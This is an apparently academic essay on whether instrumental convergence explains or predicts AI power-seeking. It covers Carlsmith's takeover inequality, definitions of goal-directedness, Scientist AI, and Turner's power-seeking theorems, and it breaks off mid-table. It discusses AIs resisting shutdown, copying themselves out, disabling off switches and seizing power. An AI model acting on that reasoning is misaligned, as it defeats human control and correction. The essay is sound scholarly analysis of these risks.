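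The agent must also care at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a long enough period to acquire the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good artificial employee would meet them. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short.

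A means may be useful for a goal without being rationally required. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an instrumentally rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has. If they are right, goal preservation, which is on Bostrom's list, could pass the test for Goal Realization but fail the test for Goal Pursuit.

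An agent might also simply dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents may still lean towards power on balance. This seems right for agents we know nothing about. But developers try to train this aversion into AI systems, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

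### Many agents will pursue it to a catastrophic degree

Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a modest way of pursuing power. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people don't expect to succeed and partly because they find the prospect unappealing.

An agent would need more than slightly wrong goals to pursue power to this degree. One that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but not a threat. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. The agent might see far less wrong with disempowering humanity than it should, or it might value something else so highly that it would judge an achievable amount of it to outweigh the harm.

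Rory Svarc makes a similar objection using nation-states, which seek power without wiping out every rival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic but reply that states deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and humans may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that AI systems might live in hostile conditions, with developers constantly replacing them and taking the products of their labour, which would make a desire for survival or power more likely to end in catastrophe. Both replies rely on facts about the agent's circumstances that the coffee robot's story leaves out.

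Carlsmith's essay is useful here because he concedes that he left "instrumental convergence" too vague in some of his earlier work. An agent may have some incentive to seek power and still have a stronger one not to. He compares the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, using the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. We can write her choice as an inequality. She will steal if

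p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the probability of success, A is how much she values the pay-out, I is how much she dislikes what she must do to get it, F is how bad failure would be, and S is how satisfied she is with her job. Suppose A is 100, I is 30, F is 80 and S is 20. With p at 0.5 the left side is −5, so she goes to work as usual. With p at 0.99 it is about 68.5, and she steals.

The same arithmetic shows why stories about superintelligence can seem persuasive. Carlsmith considers an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Failure is then so unlikely that F hardly matters. The AI can probably find one of these routes that it doesn't mind taking, so I hardly matters either. That leaves A > S, so a slight preference for ruling the world over the best alternative would be enough for the AI to attempt a takeover.

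Thorstad's objection still applies to what remains. An agent that dislikes the outcome of a takeover won't be tempted by how easy it is, and an agent that cares enough about humanity's future would give A a low or negative value. When takeover is easy, an agent may not need a strong desire for power, but it must still want power, all things considered.

### One system did it, and another did not

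Suppose an AI system copies itself to an outside server, and investigators want to know why. It is enough for them to show that copying itself served the system's goals, and that the system copied itself for that reason rather than, for instance, because it was imitating a story about an escaping robot. They don't need to show that most goals would favour copying.

Convergence still has a role in the explanation because it shows how far we can loosen the description of the goal. If the system was trying to finish a spreadsheet, the kairetic test would probably replace "finish the spreadsheet" with "achieve something that being shut down would prevent". Facts about what other possible agents would do are not part of the explanation. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that randomly selected desires would bias agents towards choices that leave less to chance. That could help us guess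 what an unknown agent will do, but it didn't cause what this system did.

Explaining why one system sought power when another didn't is a different task again, because whatever the two have in common can't account for the difference. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, thirteen models got the same maths problems, and three of them resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. The task gave all thirteen a reason to keep running, so it can't explain why those three stood out. Goal-directed optimization could explain it if only those three were optimizing, or if they were optimizing more effectively than the others. Otherwise the explanation must be something else that differs, such as their other values, their training or how they understood the instructions.

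### Explanation and forecast

No AI has disempowered humanity, so there is no such event to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* describes explanation as answering "why?" questions about phenomena in the world of our experience. Hempel also held that explanations and predictions have the same structure. The study notes *Covering Law Explanation* summarize this as the claim that an explanation is a prediction made after the fact. If so, it hardly matters that the catastrophe has not happened, because the same argument would predict it now and explain it if it happened.

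But we can sometimes predict an event without explaining it. When the horn sounds on the European side of the Bosphorus, we can predict that soldiers on the Asian side will assemble, although the horn doesn't cause them to. We also seem able to explain some events that we couldn't have predicted. Untreated syphilis helps explain a patient's paresis, a disease of the brain, because only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, even though most of them never do. Similarly, goal-directed optimization could be part of why some future AI seized power, even if most optimizing systems never tried to. Strevens would want the explanation to include the other causes too, since he requires an explanation to make the outcome at least highly probable.

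Philosophers of science distinguish models that explain an actual event from models that give only a how-possibly explanation. *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) defines a how-actually explanation as one of the form "p because q", where p and q are both actual and p holds because of q. A how-possibly explanation claims only that "p because q" is possible.

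Verreault-Julien's main example is Schelling's model of segregation, in which each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours, which means three out of eight, to be of its own type. He thinks the model accurately describes a disposition of real cities, since weak preferences do make a city susceptible to segregation. But discriminatory institutions or income differences might have segregated a given city instead. If the disposition never took effect there, the model shows only how segregation could have come about.

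The coffee robot seems to be in the same position. It may well already be true that capable agents with long-term goals are disposed to avoid shutdown when this serves those goals. Whether that disposition explains a particular refusal to shut down depends on whether it helped cause the refusal. At present, the argument can provide at most a how-possibly explanation of a takeover.

A possible explanation can still be valuable. Schelling's model challenged the assumption that segregation requires strong prejudice, and Russell's robot challenges the assumption that only a malicious machine would protect its off switch. But possible explanations are easy to come up with, and Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2021) treat how to assess their value as an open question in *How-possibly explanations in economics*.

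The argument can also support conditional predictions. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most expected utility maximizers would be tempted to seek such power unless their prospects were already very good or trying had very large downsides. If AI systems instead live among many rivals, as people do, seeking power will be risky and may rule out other things they want, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of little help in predicting what they will do.

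Turning a conditional prediction into a forecast requires estimating how likely its conditions are. Cappelen and colleagues divide the problem into three estimates: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely humans are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Multiplying made-up values of 50%, 40% and 20% gives 4%. Only the first estimate directly concerns instrumental convergence, and it is about real systems, not most possible goals.

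A forecast can justify alarm even when the probability it gives is far too low for a good explanation. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent showing power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. An argument that makes a takeover only possible, or somewhat likely, may therefore be a reasonable basis for caution but a poor explanation of any takeover that occurs.

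The table sets out what each claim requires and which factors it leaves open.

| Claim | What must be true beyond having a goal | Factors left open | What the simplified model offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power would help realize many goals | The agent can use power, and having more of it beats a named alternative | The agent's other values, the cost of getting power, whether any agent acts on the reason | An explanation |
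| Many agents will pursue power | Planning drives their behaviour, they look far enough ahead, and their other values don't outweigh the benefit | How much power they seek, by what route, and how many such agents anyone builds | A conditional prediction |
| Many agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree | They prefer the result to their best alternative, after allowing for the route and the risk of failure | Which system, which route, when, and how likely these conditions are | A how-possibly explanation and a conditional prediction |
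| One particular system sought power | Its planning produced the behaviour, and power served its own goals | The exact goal, and what most other agents would do | A how-actually explanation, if the system worked this way |
| One system sought power and another did not | The two differ in some way that affected their behaviour | Everything the two systems share | An explanation only if they differ in their goals or in how they optimize |

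## What counts as goal-directed optimization

Goal-directed optimization can make a difference to power-seeking only if some systems lack it, and whether any do depends on the definition. On the loosest definition, a system optimizes if its behaviour fits some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). On other definitions, it optimizes if describing it as having a goal predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do, or if it plans by comparing outcomes it represents internally. On the strictest, it must maximize expected utility.

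### Behaviour that fits some utility function

Every system meets this definition, even a rock lying on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what a system does over its lifetime, and 0 to every other history, then the system has maximized its utility.

It also works for behaviour that looks incoherent. Omohundro's traveller has circular preferences that keep him driving between Memphis, Chicago and New York. If we instead suppose that he values being in Memphis on Monday, Chicago on Tuesday and New York on Wednesday, the trip gives him exactly what he wants, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

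A factor that everything has can't be a difference-maker. In Woodward's test, we consider what would happen if we removed the factor, but any change to the coffee robot leaves a robot whose behaviour fits some other utility function. The factor also fails the kairetic test. "The robot's behaviour fits some utility function" is true of every possible robot, so anything that follows from a model with this statement also follows without it.

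### Behaviour that a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. For a single decision D, made in situation S with n available actions, the measure is

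MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | S) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, the probability that it makes each move in each situation, and E averages over what the mouse does. Each π′ is a prediction of how an agent with a given goal would behave at some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula measures how much better the best of these predictions is than a blind guess.

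Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction is then 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A 50% prediction averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as evidence of a goal too.

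A system can score zero, so it can lack this kind of goal-directedness. But the measure becomes trivial if the goal can be about the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about something else, such as where the mouse ends up. They see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

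An agent may perform poorly even when it is trying hard, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. They asked models to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Suppose random choices would give an average of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. It has gained 2 of the 3 possible centimetres, so it scores 2/3. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. These were early-2025 models, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the method still separates effort from ability.

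In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring systems separately on five traits that lawyers and philosophers have long used to infer intent: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They argue that these traits depend on design choices such as whether a system has persistent memory, how deeply it plans and how freely it uses tools. If so, some of the architectural details that Omohundro thought irrelevant help determine whether a system has goals.

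Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse's goal could be described as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, no longer being hungry, or even legally owning the cheese. Each description is a different goal and may give a different score. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the mouse's goal is, but it is less serious for someone looking for a difference-maker, who can choose one description and compare two mice by it.

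### Planning over represented outcomes

On the planning definition, a system engages in goal-directed optimization if it represents the outcomes of possible actions and these representations determine which action it takes. Russell's coffee-fetching robot meets this definition because it predicts that the coffee would never arrive if it were switched off, and disables its off switch for that reason.

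Behaviour alone may not reveal what a system represents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the effects of two treatments perfectly. Two different internal models match all the observed data but recommend opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. An observer who has only seen the AI treat patients who don't take the drug can't tell which model it uses.

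Researchers can also look for evidence of goal-directedness in a model's internal activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through mazes one step at a time. They trained small classifiers to read the model's map of the maze, and its next moves, from its activations. The maps were imprecise, but 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to them. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the model's own map. Many of its mistakes therefore looked like sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

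The classifiers also recovered part of a plan. The best one predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% by chance. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, but chance would give about 0.1%.

It is less clear that the plan produced the moves. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered the activations in a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way, but it also did so in 17% of runs with no door. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A habit like that could make a system gather useful things even if it hadn't worked out what they were for.

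It can also be hard to tell whether a system is planning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, contrast a chess program that searches through possible continuations with a neural network that proposes a move instantly. They describe the network as planning implicitly. One could also say that the optimization happened during training and left the network with good habits. The planning definition clearly covers the searching program, but it is unclear whether it covers the network.

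### Expected-utility maximization

An expected-utility maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This definition excludes some behaviour only if we fix what the utility function is about, such as cups of coffee delivered, before we see the behaviour. Otherwise any behaviour would count, because some utility function would fit it.

Few real planners meet this standard, since most consider only some of their options and settle for a good one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits AI errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. As models became more capable, they made fewer errors, but on hard tasks a larger share of the remaining errors was inconsistent. A maximizer with the wrong utility function would make mostly consistent errors, because it would keep pursuing the same wrong outcome.

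Why expect advanced AI to be different? Omohundro's answer was that competition and self-improvement remove exploitable preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales set out a fuller version of this argument in order to reject it:

1. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms.
2. An agent that violates any of the axioms is exploitable, meaning that someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it certainly worse off.
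3. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
4. So advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. Knowing this helps us predict what advanced AI will do.

The axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), continuity and independence. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, and prefers B for certain to some other such gamble. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C when the chance of C is the same in both.

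Bales accepts step 1, which is a theorem. He rejects step 2 because nobody has shown that violating continuity makes an agent exploitable. The closest attempt concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or anything smaller. This may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Completeness is also in doubt. An agent that can't rank tea against coffee might swap a large coffee for a tea, then the tea for a small coffee, and end up worse off. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that such an agent may make these trades but doesn't have to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a decision rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from losing this way.

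Bales challenges step 3 by observing that successful organizations can be exploitable. Suppose Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. If they form a company board and decide by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many still decide by majority vote.

Like Bostrom, he thinks that full coherence may not be worth the effort. An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences and control the goods it wants, and could cheat it more easily by lying or making threats. The effort spent making the AI's preferences coherent could instead have gone into teaching it about finance. Exact maximization over detailed outcomes is also computationally intractable, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise describes the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

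An AI that designs its own successor may have a further reason to leave the flaws in. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without this cycle must lack one of these preferences, and might pay to replace C with A when the original AI would rather have C. Bales allows that advanced AI may move closer to expected-utility maximization, especially where exploitation is likely. That claim is much weaker than step 4, but it may be all that a cautious version of Omohundro's argument needs.

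Bales's objection to step 5 matters most here, because it would stand even if all the other steps were sound. Omohundro's traveller can maximize expected utility while driving in circles, so "this AI maximizes expected utility" predicts nothing until we know something about its utility function. Bales suggests we could learn about that function by studying current training techniques, or by assuming that simple functions are more likely. *Math for AI safety* similarly says that a theory predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. So the argument needs either some of the information about training that the coffee robot's story leaves out or a substantive assumption in its place.

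### Five test cases

The table applies each definition to five systems.

| System | Fits some utility function | A goal predicts it better than rivals | Plans over represented outcomes | Maximizes expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Only if the rival is a blind guess | No | No |
| Giant lookup table | Yes | Yes | No | It chooses as if it did, but calculates nothing |
| Rule-follower that refuses certain acts | Yes | Yes, if the description includes the rule | Yes | No |
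| Text predictor imitating a schemer | Yes | No | Perhaps, on the character's behalf | No |
| Language-model agent with a task | Yes | Usually | Partly | No |

A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets the same MEG score as the perfect mouse, because MEG compares the goal's predictions only with a blind guess. A better comparison is the rule "the heating comes on when the sensor reads below 20 degrees". If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off while the room freezes, which the rule predicts and the goal doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions like this may separate true goals from ones that merely fit the usual circumstances.

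In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that works as a lookup table, storing every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone speaks to it, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and reads out the next line. Block thought the machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, could pass for an intelligent speaker while having no more intelligence than a toaster.

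Now suppose the table lists actions as well as sentences, and its makers filled it with whatever an expert planner would do in each situation. If the planner would disable its off switch, so will the table. A forecaster can treat the two alike because the same goal predicts the behaviour of both. But the table never compares outcomes, so planning explains its behaviour only because its makers filled it with a planner's choices.

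No one could build this machine, because even with only 100 possible remarks per turn, a 40-turn conversation has 10⁸⁰ versions, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that handles unfamiliar situations must therefore work out at least some of its answers, though this needn't involve planning.

**The rule-follower.** A coffee robot might plan its route carefully but refuse ever to touch its off switch, whatever the consequences. It plans, but it won't protect itself the way Russell's robot does. It could still look for permitted ways to avoid shutdown, such as asking people to leave it on.

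The robot is not an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If it won't accept even a tiny risk of breaking its rule, however large the benefit, it violates the continuity axiom. Some worry that a capable AI would learn to drop such rules to avoid exploitation. *Absolutist AI* replies that this assumes its developers rewarded it only for the value of outcomes, which they don't have to do.

A language model trained only to predict text can write a story with a convincing schemer, a character who pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own aims. To do so, the model may have to work out what the schemer would do next. The model is still better described as writing what is likely to come next than as wanting to escape. If we replace the first page of the story with a recipe, the plotting disappears, and only the first description predicts both texts. The model may represent a plan without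 choosing its words for their effects on the world.

If someone connects an AI system's words to real tools, a system that faithfully imitates a schemer would do what a schemer does. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain some existing misbehaviour, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

**The agent in a loop.** Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that gives it a task, carries out the action it chooses, shows it the result and prompts it for the next action. This is the easiest of the five systems to test because we can remove or replace the task and see what changes. Being able to replace the task is related to retargetability, a property that appears in theorems about power-seeking.

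*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine frontier models on 90 tasks in which they operated a computer as agents. The agents often pursued a task even when it was unsafe or impossible. Assuming that the agents have a goal predicts this behaviour very well, but the behaviour is weak evidence of planning, because a system that compared outcomes might have noticed that the task couldn't be done.

The planning definition is the best candidate for a difference-maker because it comes closest to the process in Russell's and Omohundro's examples, and because some systems clearly don't meet it. It is also the hardest definition to check. Measures of behaviour are useful evidence that a system meets it, provided they compare the goal with a better alternative explanation than random choice.

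### Goals, intelligence and means of acting

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think an AI could escape human control in the ways they fear only if it combined goal-directedness with intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge) and affordances (ways to act on the world). They infer that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

The test cases partly support this. A thermostat has a goal of sorts and one way to act, but no intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, one of the paper's examples, may be brilliant and have strong wishes but cannot act on them. Blockhead, a lookup table that copies a planner, is harder to fit. If we judge by its internal workings, it has neither goals nor intelligence, but with the right tools it would be as dangerous as the planner. The claim is easier to defend if we judge goals and intelligence by behaviour.

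Their own definition of goal-directedness doesn't require planning. They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that only learns how likely each label is has no goal, but one that artificially gives one label twice the weight does. By this standard, a language model trained only on human text has no goals, although later training usually gives it some. Anyone can also give it a goal by writing one into the prompt and running the model in a loop.

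They propose an intelligent system with no lasting goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system outputs only probabilities. It could help scientists form hypotheses, or check other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

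Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further. The predictor's training data distinguishes "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that it treats a person's stated wishes as facts to explain and doesn't adopt them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. If users want the system to act, they add separate code with an explicit goal, and the predictor checks each proposed action for danger.

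A natural objection is that making accurate predictions is itself a goal. A capable predictor could make its job easier by gathering more computers, or by making the world more predictable. The researchers reply that training would never reward it for doing so. They also prove a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any given level of training loss before training begins, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers are small, since a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors and training would not select for such errors. But they give no measurements to support this, and they have not yet specified a full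 procedure for labelling the data.

The bound doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The last exclusion is large because adding a loop and a task to a predictor is easy, and companies have strong reasons to do it. The resulting agent might plan to avoid shutdown even if the predictor alone never does.

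## Power-seeking theorems without the assumption of optimality

Perfect optimizers are rare, but they are convenient in mathematics because their behavior depends only on their goals and environment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) therefore assumes perfect optimization in its theorems about power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves similar theorems without that assumption. We can apply part of Strevens's test by comparing the two papers to see whether the conclusion still follows when that premise is removed.

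### States, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues used a Markov decision process, the standard model for reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. This function corresponds to the goal in the coffee example. The model does not describe how the agent came to have its reward function.

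Later rewards may count for less. If γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value when γ is 0.5, and about 90% when γ is 0.99. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward. V*_R(s, γ) is that maximum when starting from state s.

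Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Someone with money and freedom of movement could do well at almost anything they might want, and a prisoner couldn't. Since V*_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent in state s could do if its goal were R, its average over many reward functions measures how well the agent could do in general. The definition corrects this average in two ways. It subtracts R(s), because the agent can no longer do anything about the state it is already in, and it multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ, because otherwise the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1:

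POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E averages over the reward functions the agent might have.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. In a shutdown state the agent collects the same reward forever, and the average reward is 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can instead settle in either of two states, it will pick the better one. The average of the larger of two random numbers is 2/3, so the power is 2/3. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state, but can't remain in the second state for more than one step at a time. Its power is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

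These figures depend on the goal distribution, meaning which goals we assume an agent might have and how likely each is. If the agent could only ever be rewarded for being shut down, no state has more power than the shutdown state. So "more options mean more power" isn't true for every goal distribution, and any general theorem has to be about how often it is true.

### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0, for instance, can be assigned to three states in six ways. In their sense, "going right is at least as good as going left" holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make going right strictly better as make going left strictly better. They define "most" in the same way for goal distributions, by permuting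 which states get which rewards.

This is a weak sense of "most", since a tie is enough. It also compares only two options at a time. The permutations that favour right over left need not be the ones that favour left over shutdown, and the pairwise results can form a cycle, as majority votes can on Bales's company board.

The count shows that an unknown agent will probably avoid shutdown only if we also assume that the rewards are exchangeable, meaning that every permutation is equally likely. If we know that an agent's reward function ranks shutdown first, the agent will shut down even if most permutations of that function rank shutdown lower. Tarsney adopts the assumption to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, while Thorstad doubts that it tells us much about an agent that people have trained.

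### More options, more power

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have more power, for most goal distributions and at every discount rate. An agent's options at a state are the records it can produce from there of how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. A record is useful if it is the unique best for some goal. State s has at least as many options as state s′ if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every useful record available from s′ into one available from s. Turner and colleagues then say that the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′.

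The proof starts with any goal distribution that gives s′ more power than s and swaps the rewards of the same pairs of states. The agent can now gain from s everything it could gain from s′, so s has more power. Swapping the rewards again recovers the original distribution, so two different distributions can't become the same one after the swap. So at least as many distributions give s more power as give s′ more power.

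Another theorem concerns optimal agents. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment that the agent can't enter in any other way. If the agent's options after the first action contain a copy of its options after the second, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. The theorem applies to more than shutdown, and power-seeking in this sense can be considerate. For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because it can't unbreak it later.

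An agent can have more options if it stays on and still prefer to shut down under most permutations of its utilities. Suppose it can either shut down or choose between two gambles: a 70% chance of a cherry and a 30% chance of an apple, or the reverse. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If shutdown is worth 9, the better gamble is worth 7, and if shutdown is worth 10, the better gamble is worth 6.3. The agent therefore prefers to shut down in four of the six permutations. The theorems don't apply here because no permutation of the outcomes turns a certainty into a gamble.

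Exact copies are probably rare in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues get a more widely applicable result by considering agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states or repeating cycles, whatever happens along the way. In Pac-Man, walking into a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while other directions can lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

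The result covers where an agent stays but implies little about the path it takes to get there. A robot may pass through the centre of a room even though most reward functions give it no reason to stay there for ever. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that would rather end up elsewhere has to avoid it completely.

An optimal agent does not always choose the action that gives it the most power. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which an agent can go north, where its power is 3/4, or north-east, where its power is 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. We get the same numbers from three rooms in a row, connected by one-way doors, where the agent can stay in any room. North leads to the first room and north-east to the second. The agent has more power in the first room because it can reach all three from there, but an agent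 that wants to end up in the second or third would waste a step by starting in the first.

### Four end states

An agent is at a junction with two doors. One leads to a shutdown state, and the other to a hallway with doors to a library, a garden and a workshop. The agent stays forever in whichever of these four end states it enters. It values future rewards almost as much as present ones, and the rewards are exchangeable.

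Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them, shutdown has the highest reward, so an optimal agent accepts it. In the other 18, or 3/4 of the total, another end state has the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown by taking the hallway. The power of the hallway also happens to be 3/4 if the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, but that figure is the average of the largest of three rewards, not a share of the 24 assignments.

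This works only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.6 per step, the library 0.7, and the hallway nothing, with the garden and workshop worth less than the library. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is 69.3 for taking the hallway to the library and 60 for shutting down, so the agent goes to the library. With γ at 0.5, the totals are 0.7 and 1.2, and the agent shuts down because the library's higher reward doesn't make up for the unrewarded step in the hallway. An agent with γ at 0 compares only the immediate rewards of shutdown and the hallway. If the hallway's reward is exchangeable with the others, this agent avoids shutdown only half the time.

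With 99 other end states instead of three, an agent that cares about the distant future would avoid shutdown under 99% of orderings. As Thorstad points out, the result therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that at least half of the permutations favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues conjectured that this share grows with the number of options, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved it.

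### Removing optimality

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real systems rarely learn optimal policies, and that assuming optimality can make their measure of power misleading. For example, some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also defined power relative to the policies an agent knows about.

Their example has five end states. Three are easy to find, but each of the other two can be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, and a perfect optimizer, which can find all five, has a power of 5/6. The agent that knows only the three does better in the direction with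 two easy end states, while the perfect optimizer does better in the direction with the two that are hard to find.

That definition changes how we measure power, but not the theorems about optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli changed the theorems themselves by describing decision-making as a function that takes a parameter setting θ and returns p(X | θ), the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X. The parameter can be a utility function inside the agent, or the reward function that engineers use to train it (Turner had come to doubt that trained systems simply pursue their rewards).

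Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and B a larger one. The decision-making function is retargetable from A to B, n times over, if there are n permutations that meet these conditions:

1. Whenever a setting θ makes A more likely than B, applying any of the n permutations to θ makes B more likely than A.
2. Every setting that results is one that the parameter is allowed to take.
3. The results are all different, so that no two permutations, and no two starting settings, lead to the same one.

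It follows that among the permutations of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A, so B is at least as likely as A under at least n/(n + 1) of them. In the four-state example, n is 3 because shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of the library, the garden or the workshop. These swaps turn each of the six orderings that favour shutdown into three that don't, which gives the other 18 orderings. The fraction is 3/(3 + 1), the same 3/4 as before.

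Neither the condition nor the proof involves optimality. Turner and Tadepalli show that the condition covers agents that choose the worst option, agents that settle for any option above some threshold (satisficers), and agents that choose better options more often without always choosing the best (Boltzmann-rational agents). It also covers agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, and quantilizers, which pick at random from some top fraction of the options. More generally, the result holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller one.

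The table shows the chance that the agent avoids shutdown under several rules in the four-state example, if the end states are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order.

| Decision rule | Shutdown ranked 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best end state | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
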